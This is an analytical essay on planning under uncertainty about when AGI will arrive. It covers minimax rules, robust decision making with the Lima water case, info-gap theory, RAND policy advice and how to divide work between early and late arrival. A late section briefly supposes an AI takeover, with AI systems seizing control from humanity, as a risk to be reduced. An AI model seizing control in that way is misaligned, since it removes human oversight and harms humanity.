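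Whether that is too much depends on how sure the ministry is of the 1%. If the true chance were 50%, Middle would yield only 4.07 on average and Mixed 6.50. A ministry that can't rule out either probability might gladly give up 1.06 points to avoid losing 2.43, but one with good evidence for 1% hardly needs that protection.

The worst-case rule is also very sensitive to which outcomes are listed. Suppose an adviser adds a fourth possibility, that AI arrives within six months, when only emergency measures do any good. Fast yields 3 points in that case and the other plans yield nothing. Mixed's lowest payoff falls to 0 while Fast's stays at 2, so under this rule the ministry should now choose Fast, even if the adviser thinks the new possibility has a one-in-a-million chance.

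Minimax regret handles this better, since Mixed has a regret of only 3 in the new outcome. But its recommendation depends on which plans are on the list. Suppose the ministry keeps the original three periods and considers a fifth plan, a huge research programme that yields 18 points if AI arrives late, 0 if it arrives in the middle period and −1 if it arrives early. Mixed's largest regret rises to 11, because it now falls 11 points short of the best plan for late arrival. The new programme's largest regret is also 11, and Slow's is 10. Under this rule, the ministry should therefore switch from Mixed to Slow because of a programme it will reject, which is hard to justify.

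A planner who finds the worst-case rule too pessimistic can use one that Leonid Hurwicz suggested, which takes a weighted average of each plan's best and worst payoffs. The more optimistic she is, the more weight she gives the best payoff. Mixed scores highest until that weight passes about 55%, after which Slow does, because its best payoff is 12. The planner no longer has to estimate the chance of early arrival, but she has to choose a number for her optimism, which may be no easier to defend.

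### Robust decision making

In 1982, while a British fleet was sailing to the Falkland Islands, sceptics at RAND challenged the combat modellers there to predict how the war would go. The forces on both sides were known, and the modellers had weeks to do the analysis. They declined, saying that their simulations existed to give insight. The sceptics wondered what that insight was worth if nobody trusted the models' predictions.

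The answer that grew out of such debates was to stop using the model to make one forecast and to look instead for the assumptions that would make a plan fail, as in the terrorism insurance study. Lempert and his colleagues at RAND turned this idea into a method called robust decision making. It usually goes like this:

1. The people involved list their goals, the candidate plans and the things they are uncertain about, and build a model that connects them.
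2. Analysts run every plan through hundreds or thousands of futures. Each future is one combination of values for the uncertain quantities, and none needs a probability.
3. They search the results for the conditions under which each plan misses its goals. Statistical software helps to find short descriptions, such as "demand is high and rainfall is low".
4. They revise the plans to repair these weaknesses, often by adding measures that start only if a warning sign appears, and run them again.
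5. They compare the trade-offs between the surviving plans and leave the choice to the people responsible.

"Acceptably well" has no single definition. If the ministry wants at least 6 points, Mixed succeeds in all three periods, Middle in two, and Fast and Slow in one each. If it wants at least 8 points, Mixed never succeeds and each of the others succeeds in one period. Analysts can set the threshold in terms of regret instead, but someone still has to choose it.

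### Water for Lima

Lima, the capital of Peru, gets about 6 millimetres of rain a year. Its water utility planned to spend billions of dollars by 2040 on reservoirs, tunnels, treatment works and desalination plants, and had based the programme on a projection of demand and the historical climate. In a World Bank project, *Robust Decision-Making in the Water Sector* (Kalra, Groves and colleagues, 2015) tested 14 proposed investments against other possibilities.

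The team counted the water supply as reliable if it met at least 90% of demand 90% of the time. The existing system just passed, at 90.4%. They combined different levels of demand and river flow into 300 futures for 2040. Demand ranged from about 730 million to 1,790 million cubic metres a year, compared with 855 million at the time of the study and a projection of 1,125 million. Changes in river flow ranged from −60% to +90%, in line with the extremes of climate models' rainfall projections. They simulated each future twice, once assuming that the utility could build every project and once assuming that legal or environmental obstacles blocked three difficult ones.

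The 14 projects can be combined in more than 16,000 ways. For each future, software picked the combination that should supply the most water within a given budget, and the team tested the combinations picked most often across all 300 futures. At three quarters of the full budget, this left five candidates. One was reliable in every future where any of the others was, so the team could choose among the five without agreeing on which future was likely.

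| What the utility builds, if nothing is blocked | Cost | Where supply is reliable in 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | – | Only if demand stays below about 920 million cubic metres, or lower still if rivers shrink |
| Six projects | $1.24 billion | At about the projected demand, if rivers flow as in the past |
| Ten projects | $1.83 billion | In a few more futures, with higher demand or lower flow |
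| Everything that can be built together | $2.48 billion | In no more futures than with ten projects |

The two largest projects that the ten-project plan leaves out would have served the north of the city, where three cheaper projects already met demand in all 300 futures. Leaving them out until after 2040 saves over $600 million and has no downside in any future the team examined. This is the study's strongest result, and it doesn't depend on how likely each future is.

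The choice between six projects and ten is harder. A planner who trusted the official projection and the historical climate would stop at six. The other four cost about $590 million and help in what Kalra and colleagues call "a few futures". Counting those futures can't show whether the money is well spent, because nobody has said that the 300 futures are equally likely. The team calls the number 300 arbitrary and says 250 or 500 might have worked as well. To decide on the extra four projects, the utility needs at least a rough idea of how likely high demand or low rivers are, or a way to postpone the decision.

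The second set of runs showed that without two of the difficult projects, supply would be reliable only if demand stayed below the projection. Spending more than $1.24 billion on the remaining projects would then help in just one of the 300 futures, so the team advised the utility to invest in using less water instead. They gave the same advice for the many futures in which the whole building programme wouldn't be enough. Looking only for the best set of construction projects at the projected demand wouldn't have raised the question of whether to reduce water use instead of building.

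Kalra and colleagues report that the study also helped the utility win support from its regulators. A member of the utility's staff co-wrote the paper, so this is the team's account of its own success. There is also no way to compare the result with what would have happened if Lima had planned in the usual way.

### Searching around a best guess

Robust decision making is meant to cover the whole range of plausible futures. In Yakov Ben-Haim's info-gap theory, the planner starts with her best estimate and the worst result she would accept. She then calculates how wrong the estimate could be before each plan's result falls below that minimum, and chooses the plan that tolerates the largest error.

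Which plan is more robust depends on the lowest expected value the ministry will accept. Suppose its best estimate of the chance of early arrival is 5%, and it wants an expected value of at least 6.9. Middle meets this target until the chance reaches 15% and Mixed only until it reaches 10%, so Middle is more robust. If the ministry would accept 6.5, Mixed is more robust, because it meets that target up to a 50% chance, while Middle fails at 20%.

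Moshe Sniedovich, the theory's best-known critic, objects that its users search only around an estimate they have already said is poor. He has called it a "voodoo decision theory". In the example, the case for Middle depends on how the plans perform when the chance is between 5% and 15%. If the true chance is 40%, Middle is worth 4.88 and Mixed 6.60, and the ministry could not have seen this from the comparison at 6.9. Defenders reply that the estimate is the best one available, so it is worth knowing how far it can be wrong. That reply is fair when the theory is used to check a reasonably good estimate. For the date of AGI, where forecasters' medians have been decades apart, Sniedovich's objection seems decisive to me.

 

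### Do the probabilities come back in?

Bayesians, who think a rational planner should put a probability on anything she is unsure of, make the more general objection that choosing which futures to test involves judging how likely they are. The Lima team included river flows 60% below the historical level but not 90% below, presumably because they judged the larger drop too unlikely to include, although they didn't write down a probability.

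Bayesians can also appeal to a mathematical result. Roughly, if a plan is not beaten in every outcome by another plan or by a random choice among other plans, some set of probabilities gives it the highest expected value. A planner who picks such a plan by some other rule is therefore acting as if she held those probabilities, and might as well state them so others can check them.

A planner who ignores probabilities can also make choices that no probabilities would justify. Suppose Mixed works only half as well as the ministry thought and yields 3, 3.5 and 3.5 points. Its lowest payoff is still the highest among the four plans, and its largest regret, 8.5, is still the smallest, so a planner using either rule would still choose it. But a lottery that gives Fast and Middle a 40% chance each and Slow a 20% chance would yield 4, 6 and 5.6 points on average, which is more than Mixed yields in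 every period. At least one of those three plans therefore has a higher expected value than Mixed, whatever the probabilities are.

Supporters of robust methods reply that deciding whether a future is plausible enough to test is easier than giving it a probability, and that people who disagree about the odds can often agree to test the futures that worry each of them. They also argue that the mathematical result shows that suitable probabilities exist, but not that the planner believes them or that a divided committee could agree on them. Finally, they say that robust decision making doesn't require anyone to follow the worst-case rule. For example, an analyst who saw that the weakened version of Mixed had a regret of at least 6.5 in every period would ask the planners to look for something better.

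Their best reply is that probabilities can come in at the end, when everyone knows which ones matter. The ministry can test its four original plans against every way of dividing 100% among the three periods in steps of ten percentage points. There are 66 of these:

| Plan | Has the highest expected value | Is no more than 2 points below the highest |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 18 of 66 | 34 of 66 |
| Middle | 16 | 33 |
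| Slow | 15 | 27 |
| Mixed | 16 | **50** |

In the one remaining case, Middle and Mixed tie for first place. Mixed is rarely the best plan, but it is seldom far behind. In all 16 cases where it is more than 2 points behind, one of the three periods has a probability of at least 80%. This condition is useful, though the counts mean little because they give all 66 forecasts equal weight. If the ministry can accept a loss of up to 2 points, it can choose Mixed unless it is at least 80% sure of one period. It does not have to decide whether the probability of early arrival is 10% or 40%, and people who disagree about the date may still agree that no period reaches 80%.

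RAND researchers did something similar in an early study of climate policy. They compared a carbon tax alone with a tax plus subsidies for clean technology in 1,611 futures, and mapped which beliefs would favour each. The tax alone was better under the belief that new technologies would spread easily and climate damage would be small, while the combination was better under most other beliefs. They then had a computer vary the remaining assumptions in search of a future that would overturn this conclusion, and it found none. Such a search makes it harder for analysts to pick only futures that suit them, but it doesn't fully answer the Bayesian objection, because the computer can find only futures that the model can produce.

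A Bayesian could do all of this too, by working out break-even probabilities for each plan. The two sides differ most when a planner has a probability but doesn't trust it. A Bayesian who believes 1% should choose Middle. If she gives equal weight to two experts, one who says 1% and one who says 50%, her probability should be 25.5% and she should choose Mixed. A robust planner with the same two experts would also choose Mixed but would refuse to weight them. Bayesians are right that nobody can plan without judging what is likely, but it doesn't follow that planners should start by arguing about probabilities.

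### RAND's advice on AGI

In their RAND report, Sarma and colleagues apply this kind of thinking to AGI, but without a simulation model. They advise governments to use forecasts to decide which scenarios to prepare for, rather than plan around a single date. They compare this to defence planning, where officials prepare for a war over Taiwan or another attack like that of September 11 without first agreeing on how likely it is, because it is plausible and would have serious consequences.

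This is sensible, but "plausible" is vague. A government that considers AGI in 2028 plausible has reason to make some plan for it, but it is hard to see how it could decide whether to assign that plan ten officials or ten thousand without at least a rough probability.

The report then sorts policies by how much they depend on when transformative AI arrives. It argues that some investments are worthwhile whether that happens in 2030, in 2050 or through an approach quite different from today's. Other policies make sense only on particular timelines.

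| Type of policy | Examples from the report | When to act |
|---|---|---|
| Useful across scenarios | Technical expertise in government, the ability to evaluate AI systems, tracking of capabilities, forums for international coordination | Now |
| Depends on short timelines | Aggressive safety requirements in the near term | If the evidence supports short timelines |
| Depends on long timelines | Waiting to see how AI affects jobs before helping workers adjust | If the evidence supports long timelines |

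The investments in the top row build institutions and skills, which keep their value even if the technology changes. A team that can test AI systems for dangerous abilities is useful whichever company builds them and whatever method it uses.

However, these investments are less robust than the classification suggests. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that some leaders of AI companies expect human-level AI between 2026 and 2029, and that many of the preparations might not mature by then. These preparations resemble Middle in the four-plan example, which builds a regulator and yields nothing if AI arrives early. The report therefore recommends starting immediately and prioritizing measures that work quickly. That amounts to moving some of the money from Middle to Fast, so the arrival date still affects the choice.

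In a footnote, the report also describes the difference between AGI in 2027 and AGI in 2030 as "a distinction of limited operational consequence". But a government planning in early 2026 would have about one year to prepare for the earlier date and about four for the later one. A new evaluation team might be ready by 2030 but not by 2027.

### The costs of preparing too much or too little

Sarma and colleagues describe a common argument for planning on short timelines, which is that preparing too late does much more harm than preparing too early. If AI arrives in the early 2030s and nobody has prepared, companies may deploy dangerous systems without safeguards, and governments may regulate in a panic. If a government prepares in the 2020s and AI arrives in 2050, it has paid early for expertise and monitoring that it can use anyway.

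Over-preparation also does harm, though the harm is harder to see. Money spent on speculative dangers can't go to present ones. Complicated rules favour large companies that can afford lawyers, and restrictions on openly available models could concentrate power in a few firms. Rules might also hamper people who use AI for defence, or deter researchers from starting projects, and there would be no way to count the projects lost. According to the report, a planner who takes the asymmetry argument to its limit can justify almost any precaution by pointing to a possible catastrophe.

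When people dispute the probabilities, a planner can choose actions that are valuable across scenarios. This works for funding an evaluation team, which costs little compared with the harm it might prevent. It doesn't work for the measures people disagree about most, such as strict licensing of new models, which could be very valuable on one timeline and costly on another. For these, a planner has to weigh the error of adopting an unnecessary measure against the error of omitting a necessary one, as in the percentile rule for dates.

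The report makes such a comparison for security. It says policies against dangerous capabilities should assume the shorter of the plausible timelines, because being caught unprepared is substantially worse than building evaluation infrastructure too soon, but it doesn't estimate how much worse. It recommends that governments support AI research, talent and computing infrastructure whatever the timeline, because stopping and starting is expensive. For jobs and wages, it says governments can respond to effects they observe, but must build the means to respond, such as retraining programmes, years ahead.

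Support for AI research is on this list partly because the report treats American leadership in AI as a goal. Someone who thinks faster progress raises the risk of catastrophe wouldn't count a research subsidy as useful in every scenario. A policy can therefore look robust because the analyst considered only one set of values.

### Why forecast at all?

Sarma and colleagues argue that governments still need forecasting research even if the best investments are the same on every timeline. Under a flexible strategy, they say, officials need it to know what to watch, to separate real gains in capability from faults in the tests, and to decide when to reconsider policies that depend on a date. Forecasting also helps officials identify those policies.

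They think some forecasts are more reliable than others. They rate trends in computing power and investment, and the general shift towards earlier timelines, as strong signals. They rate the assumption that more computing power will keep improving AI as a medium signal, and forecasts of a particular year as weak. A government could therefore make good use of a forecast of next year's computing power while giving little weight to anyone's median date for AGI.

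Officials often ignore forecasts because a 20% chance of some event doesn't show them whether anything they do would change it. They would learn more from two conditional forecasts, such as a 20% chance if the government does nothing and 12% if it adopts a certain policy. The four-plan example leaves this out, because it assumes that the ministry's choice has no effect on when AI arrives. But a forecast of early arrival might attract investment and bring the date forward, or prompt regulation and push it back. The report's example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at regular intervals. The semiconductor industry adopted it as a target, which helped to make it come true.

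### Scenarios without probabilities

Some planners describe a few scenarios for AI, such as a slowdown, steady progress and rapid acceleration, and choose not to assign them probabilities. This can help a group that disagrees, because someone who thinks acceleration is absurd can discuss how to respond to it without conceding that it is likely. Each person can also start with a scenario they find believable before considering the others.

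The drawback is that readers will supply their own weights. Many will probably treat the scenarios as equally likely, and the result then depends on how the writer divided the future. With equal weights on early, middle and late arrival, Mixed has the highest average, at 6.67 points. If the writer splits late arrival into three scenarios, one for each of three decades, and the ministry weights all five equally, Slow averages 7.6 points and Mixed 6.8. The ranking changes even though nobody has learned anything new about AI.

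A set of scenarios without probabilities helps planners find where a plan fails, but gives them little guidance on how much to spend on fixing the failure. One compromise is to design plans without weighting the scenarios, then state how likely each scenario would have to be for a different plan to become the best.

Planners can also design a strategy to work whichever scenario occurs. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose one for the United States. They worry that a race to AGI, driven by the belief that the first country to get there will dominate its rivals, could itself lead to war. Drawing on the Cold War, they recommend making the AI industry more resilient and developing defences against rivals' AI-enabled weapons. Their aim is to avoid disaster whatever course AGI takes and to keep options open, rather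 than to win the race or slow it down. Showing that this strategy is robust in the sense used in Lima would require comparing it with racing and with a negotiated slowdown across many futures, including some in which the main danger comes from the AI systems themselves.

### Has anyone done the full analysis for AI?

No well-known study does for AI policy what the Lima study did for water. RAND's examples of where it uses robust decision making include water planning, energy and coastal resilience. *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI*, a project proposal on the forum LessWrong that cites work from 2026, states that its author knew of no computational modelling of this kind in AI governance. That is one person's knowledge of a scattered field, so smaller or unpublished studies may exist.

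*Rebooting AI Governance*, another LessWrong essay, had already argued for using these methods on AI, partly because AI governance deals with a system of both people and technology. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, argues more broadly that such methods could repair communication between policy experts, decision-makers and the public in a fast-changing world.

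The LessWrong proposal uses a conflict over Taiwan to show why a few hand-written scenarios may not be enough. China might blockade Taiwan to stop exports of chips, blockade it to stop imports of materials, or invade. Taiwan's chip factories might be destroyed, defended, captured intact or left without staff. The United States might or might not have stockpiled chips, built its own factories or offered visas to Taiwanese engineers. Three kinds of attack, four fates for the factories and eight combinations of American preparations make 96 cases, without counting differences in how capable AI is at the time. A computer can test a policy in all of them and list the combinations in which it fails.

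Robust decision making needs a model that calculates how each plan would turn out under each set of assumptions. Analysts planning Lima's water supply could calculate how much water a reservoir would deliver because engineers understand rivers and pipes. Nobody has a comparable model of how a licensing rule changes the chance of an AI catastrophe. Analysts can use several competing models without agreeing on one, but each model still needs a believable account of cause and effect. If all the models leave out the same mechanism, running them thousands of times won't reveal the mistake, but it will make the results look well tested. The proposal raises the related worry that think tanks that built their strategies on one common model might all fail in the same way.

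Analysts could start with narrower questions whose mechanisms they understand better, such as how many trained evaluators a government would need. They could vary the rate of AI progress, the number of new models and the time it takes to train staff, find the combinations in which the government falls behind, and compare the cost of hiring early with the effects of the resulting delays. A ministry could then see whether a particular plan for its evaluation team depends on AI arriving late, although the analysis would not estimate the chance of catastrophe.

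## How should work be divided between early and late arrival?

A government that hires AI evaluators now rather than in 2030 is spending money in case AI arrives early. People who work on AI risk make a similar choice when they pick a career, as do grant-makers when they divide a budget. A grant-maker may have to choose between funding a safety technique for today's models and a scholarship for a sixteen-year-old, and the scholarship will achieve little if AI arrives in 2028.

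Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note by Mia Taylor and the philosopher Will MacAskill, compares timelines by their probability and their leverage, which is the good that a given effort would do if that timeline turned out to be true. Effort should go where the product of the two is highest. Suppose AI has a 20% chance of arriving early and an 80% chance of arriving late. A year of work on early arrival is then the better choice if it would do more than four times as much good in an early scenario as a year of work on late arrival would do in a late one.

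Someone can therefore think late arrival is much more likely and still be right to work on early arrival. Two people can also agree on how likely each arrival date is but choose opposite careers because they disagree about leverage, which researchers have studied far less than arrival dates.

### Why a community can hedge while individuals specialise

The first few people to work on a problem usually achieve more per person than the next thousand. Suppose 1,000 people are preparing for AI, early arrival has a 25% chance, and each doubling of the work on either scenario adds the same benefit. If nobody else joins them, the best split matches the probabilities, with 250 people on early arrival and 750 on late. But if AI arrives late, governments and companies will have had time to join, and their work will reduce the need for the original group to work on late arrival.

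| Outsiders who will join if AI arrives late | Best number of the 1,000 on early arrival | Best number on late arrival |
|---|---|---|
| None | 250 | 750 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 500 |
| 3,000 | 1,000 | 0 |

The chance of early arrival is 25% in every row. With 3,000 outsiders on the way, the whole group should work on early arrival, even though late arrival is three times as likely.

In less extreme cases the group should cover both scenarios, but individual members don't have to. For example, an engineer at a leading AI company and a first-year student might both give early arrival a 40% chance. The engineer's work would yield 10 points if she prepared for early arrival and it happened, and 4 if she prepared for late arrival and that happened. The student's figures are 1 and 8. The engineer therefore expects 4 points from preparing for early arrival and 2.4 from preparing for late, while the student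 expects 0.4 and 4.8. Together they expect 8.8 points if each specialises in the scenario where she expects more, compared with 5.8 if each splits her time equally.

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, recommends a portfolio of separate efforts aimed at different arrival dates, rather than one strategy meant to cope with them all. Separate efforts can do worse than a single strategy. In the four-plan example, a ministry that gave half its money to Fast and half to Slow would expect 4.9 points if benefits rose in proportion to spending, compared with 6.75 for Mixed. Separate efforts do best when people have different skills, or when the first pound spent on a problem achieves much more than the last. Someone also needs to track how effort is divided overall. If everyone changes jobs in response to the same alarming news, the community loses its hedge, even though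 each person may have had a good reason to move.

### What raises leverage if AI arrives early

Neglect, the effect in the table above, is the most common argument for working on early arrival. Another is that early arrival is easier to predict. If AI arrives in 2028, people preparing for it probably already know which companies will build it, roughly how it will work and who will be in government, whereas people preparing for arrival in 2045 have to guess all of this.

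People also argue that early arrival is more dangerous, so there is more risk to remove. But greater danger can raise or lower the value of extra work, because work achieves most when success and failure are about equally likely. If a piece of work raises the odds of success by a small fixed percentage, the chance of success rises by an amount roughly proportional to *p* × (1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of success without the work.

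| | *p* if early | *p* if late | Gain if early, relative to late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 50% | 95% | 5.3 times as large |
| Pessimist | 5% | 50% | 0.19 times as large |

The optimist and the pessimist about AI safety both think early arrival is much more dangerous than late arrival. The optimist should favour work on early arrival, because most of the danger she can reduce is there. The pessimist should lean towards work on late arrival, where success is still possible. So people who argue about when to expect AI may actually disagree about how hard it is to make AI safe.

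Working on early arrival first also keeps options open. If AI doesn't come soon, people can turn to slower projects, while someone who starts with a slow project can't get the years back if it does. This is a good reason to postpone work that people could do just as well in 2032, but some work takes so long that they have to start it now.

### What raises leverage if AI arrives late

In his 2014 essay *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, Ord asked which kinds of work people should do decades before a threat and which they should leave until it is close. (An existential risk is a threat to humanity's survival or long-term potential.) He argued that people are "nearsighted" about time. Someone who spends ten years making one kind of AI safer may find that engineers have moved on to another kind or would have solved the problem anyway. Direct research on a distant threat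 is therefore better done later.

Other kinds of work are better done early. Correcting a field's direction saves more effort the sooner it happens, and a skill learned at 20 is useful for longer than one learned at 50. Recruitment compounds, since recruits find more recruits, and Ord thought an hour of early movement-building could well produce a hundred hours of later work. Some research also has to happen in sequence, because each step depends on the one before. He was least sure of this last reason for starting early, because his examples from business suggested starting only a couple of years ahead.

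He thought it quite plausible that direct research in 2014 had less than a tenth of the value it would have later, and that work on growth or direction had ten times as much. He advised concentrating on growth and direction for about a decade, which ended in 2024, then moving towards research on specific risks. A survey had put the median date for roughly human-level AI at 2040, or 2050 among leading researchers, so he was planning for a threat 25 to 35 years away. In his 2026 essay, his own median for transformative AI is 12 years away. By his 2014 reasoning, direct research should now get a larger share of the effort than it did then.

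Growth can still make a large difference if AI arrives late. Forethought's note puts the past growth of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources, at 10–25% a year. At those rates, a community would be 2 to 6 times as large after 8 years and 6 to 56 times as large after 18. The top of that range is hard to believe, since movements run out of easy recruits and sometimes collapse.

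Career stage matters for similar reasons. A student may have little influence by 2028 but could be running a government department by 2045. A campaigner who thinks the present US government won't listen also has a reason to focus on late arrival, since a later government might. On the other hand, AI may take over some of the work if there is more time. If there is a 50% chance that AI systems will do a piece of research before anyone needs it, doing it by hand now is about half as valuable.

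### Two models that give opposite answers

Cotton-Barratt tried to weigh some of these arguments numerically. He counted AI arriving within 20 years as early and AI arriving in the 50 years after that as late. He collected estimates from researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

| Input | Median estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of early arrival, relative to late | 0.22 | 0.17 to 1.7 |
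| How well today's work fits early arrival, relative to late | 1.5 | 0.5 to 3 |
| Total work the late problem will receive, relative to the early one | 10 | 1.4 to 30 |
| Work already done on the late problem, relative to the early one | 3 | 1 to 10 |

His direct-work model assumes that an extra year of work now doesn't change how much other people do. If each doubling of the work adds the same benefit, an extra year is worth a tenth as much on a problem that will receive ten times as much work. Working on early arrival is then about 3.3 times as valuable as working on late arrival (0.22 × 1.5 × 10).

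His growth model assumes the opposite, that work attracts more work. An effort that makes a field 1% larger today keeps it 1% larger until AI arrives. A 1% increase adds the same benefit to a small field as to a large one, so it no longer matters how many people will join later. But it takes less effort to add 1% to a field where little work has been done, which favours early arrival by a factor of 3. The ratio of the value of early-arrival work to late-arrival work is then 0.22 × 3, or 0.66, so work on late arrival is about one and a half times as valuable.

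Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie between the two models, and he leaned weakly towards more work on early arrival. The inputs are too uncertain to support a much stronger conclusion. Combining the lowest estimate of every input in the direct-work model gives 0.12, and combining the highest gives 153. He acknowledged that replacing one colleague's estimates with another's could reverse the conclusion.

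The estimates are also old. His early period ends in 2035, five years after Kokotajlo's median for AI that matches top experts and three years before Ord's median for transformative AI. If early and late arrival were now equally likely and nothing else had changed, the direct-work model would give 15 and the growth model 3, so both results would favour work on early arrival. But other things have changed, including how much work people have done on each problem, so anyone relying on either figure would need new estimates first.

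### A book that takes five years

After publishing *The Precipice*, his book on existential risk, Ord thought there was no time to write another before AI became transformative. He has since changed his mind about the strength of that argument. In Forethought's essay on broad timelines, he estimates that a book takes about five years to have a real impact, counting the planning, the search for a publisher, the writing, the wait for publication and at least a year for people to absorb it. He gives transformative AI about a 1 in 5 chance of arriving in that time. If a book that comes too late is worth nothing, a new one keeps

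0.8 × 100% + 0.2 × 0 = 80%

of the value it would have if AI were no concern.

The 80% figure depends on Ord's distribution. Under Kokotajlo's, which has a median of 2030, a five-year project begun in 2026 would keep less than half its value. Ord's figure is also a little high, because a book keeps influencing people for years, and AI that arrived in the sixth year would cut that influence short.

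A writer also has to compare the book with her other options. Suppose that, ignoring AI, it would do three times as much good as her best quick project. After the 20% discount, it would do 2.4 times as much. If the neglect of AI safety doubles the value of quick work now, the book is still better, by 2.4 to 2, but if neglect triples that value, the quick project is better. Ord thinks neglect can matter more than the risk of finishing too late. He guesses that when someone's best option takes 5 to 10 years to produce results, it remains her best option about half the time after she allows for AI timelines.

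Ord's other examples of slow projects include research fields, doctorates and long careers in government. In 2009 he helped found Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to effective charities, and more than 10,000 people have joined since. About ten years ago Allan Dafoe was trying to start the field of AI governance, which now has hundreds of practitioners. These examples show what slow work can achieve, but Ord chose them knowing that they had succeeded. An estimate of the average return on slow projects would also have to include the organisations that folded and the books that went unread.

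Ord adds that planning for late arrival should change how people work as well as what they work on. By 2035, today's leading AI companies may have failed in a crash, limits on chip exports may have led China to build a strong chip industry of its own, and high unemployment may have made strict regulation popular. He advises people planning for that world to be more open to ideas that wouldn't work today and to spend less time on daily AI news. He also advises them to be less willing to compromise their values to please the current leaders of companies and governments, or to make claims that will look discredited if AI takes longer.

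### A two-year master's degree

*Timelines to what?*, a 2026 post by Trevor Levin of the grant-maker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), works through a career choice in which the better option changes twice. Someone is deciding whether to take a master's degree in public policy from January 2027 to December 2028 or go straight into a junior policy job. The degree would make her 40% more effective each year until the end of 2036, after which the rest of her CV would matter more. Levin assumes her impact is otherwise constant.

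If she treats a median date at the end of 2033 as a deadline, she has seven years of work without the degree, or five years at 1.4 times the impact with it. Those five years are worth seven without the degree, so the two options are equally good.

Levin then replaces the median with a spread of arrival dates in four-year periods, and the degree comes out slightly ahead. If her work stops mattering once AI arrives, taking the degree loses her at most two years of ordinary work, which happens if AI arrives at the end of 2028. If AI arrives after 2036, she gains the equivalent of 1.2 years. The better choice therefore depends on how probable early and late arrival are.

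Levin's main proposal is to stop treating the arrival of AI as a deadline. People will make some of the most important decisions about AI before it reaches a given threshold and others afterwards, such as how to use its abilities once it is safe. Levin asked Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, how he would distribute the importance of those decisions over time, and Greenblatt endorsed a rough set of shares. These shares fall later than Greenblatt's forecast for full automation of AI research, to which he gives about a 50% chance by March 2031. Levin then multiplied each share by a weight for leverage.

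| Period | Share of decision importance | Leverage weight | Share after weighting | Her impact without the degree | Her impact with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% | 1 | 0 |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% | 1 | 1.4 |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% | 1 | 1.4 |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13% | 1 | 1 |

Without the leverage weights, going straight to work scores 100 and the degree scores 1.4 × 25 + 1.4 × 20 + 40 = 103. Levin calls this a more decisive win, but the margin is only 3%. With the weights, the degree clearly loses, scoring about 74 for every 100 points from going straight to work. He compares this to a fire where it is better to arrive immediately with a weaker hose.

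The result depends on the weight of 3 given to the years before 2029. If she studies, she loses 15 points times that weight and gains 40% of the 45 points in the next two periods, or 18. The loss and the gain are equal when the weight is 1.2.

| Leverage weight before 2029 | Value of the degree if going straight to work is worth 100 | Boost from the degree needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 104 | 33% |
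| 1.2 | 100 | 40% |
| 2 | 86 | 67% |
| 3 | 74 | 100% |

The weight on the years after 2036 can't change which option is better, because she is equally effective in those years either way. At a weight of 3, the degree would have to double her impact to be worth taking.

Levin crudely adapted his weights from the median answers to a slightly different question in a 2024 internal survey at Coefficient Giving. He says they may be totally wrong, though he finds the arguments for higher ratios about as good as those for lower ones. Anyone using his method for a real decision should spend most of their time on the weight before 2029, because an error of ten percentage points in the share of decisions after 2036 would matter much less.

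The model also counts her work only toward decisions made in the same period. A policy she drafted in 2028 might shape a decision in 2031, which would strengthen the case for starting immediately. Levin is on a four-year leave from a master's degree and thinks he probably won't return to it. But he points out that a degree is fairly flexible, since its holder can use it in whatever situation she finds in 2032. Research designed for AI in 2040 is riskier, because the researcher has to guess what the situation will be.

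### How good is the future that the work would save?

Greenblatt's shares describe when important decisions will happen, while MacAskill and Taylor look at how much is at stake in each scenario. In their note for Forethought, they point out that preventing an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from humanity, is worth more if the future would otherwise be good. The benefit is the reduction in takeover risk multiplied by the value of a future without a takeover.

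They each estimated that value for three dates by which AI might fully automate its own research and development. They assumed that nearly all the value lies in getting close to the best possible future, and multiplied the chances of avoiding four obstacles to it. They estimated each chance on the assumption that humanity had already avoided a takeover and the obstacles in the rows above. Extreme concentration of power means that fewer than 20 people control almost all the world's resources.

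| | Taylor 2027 | Taylor 2035 | Taylor 2045 | MacAskill 2027 | MacAskill 2035 | MacAskill 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe, such as war or an engineered pandemic | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| People with good enough values have power | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| They reflect well and can trade with people who disagree | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
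| **Value of the future** | **0.21** | **0.27** | **0.14** | **0.044** | **0.068** | **0.043** |

Taylor's figure for 2045 appears to be a slip, because her four percentages multiply to about 0.16. Correcting it doesn't change the order of her three dates.

Taylor and MacAskill both rate arrival in 2035 highest. They think a very early date makes extreme concentration of power more likely, because AI would improve fast and institutions would have little time to react, and that a late date gives China and other authoritarian countries more influence. Taylor's estimates are three to five times as high as MacAskill's, mainly because he sets a stricter standard for good enough values, but this has little effect on the comparison between dates.

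By these estimates, someone who wants to prevent a takeover should prefer to work on the 2027 scenario only if she could reduce the risk by 29% more than in 2035 (on Taylor's figures) or 54% more (on MacAskill's). For example, a cut of one percentage point in 2035 is worth as much as a cut of about 1.3 to 1.5 points in 2027. This assumes the two scenarios are equally likely. If she thinks the 2027 scenario is half as likely, she needs 2.6 to 3.1 times the reduction.

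MacAskill and Taylor find it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately would clear the lower hurdle, and suggest that they focus on the shorter timelines. They think funders should instead focus on dates closer to 2035. If AI comes soon, skilled people will be scarcer than money, and nobody could usefully spend tens of billions of dollars before it arrives. With more time, a funder can build organisations and train staff, and may eventually be able to pay for large numbers of reliably controlled AI systems that are about as capable as human researchers.

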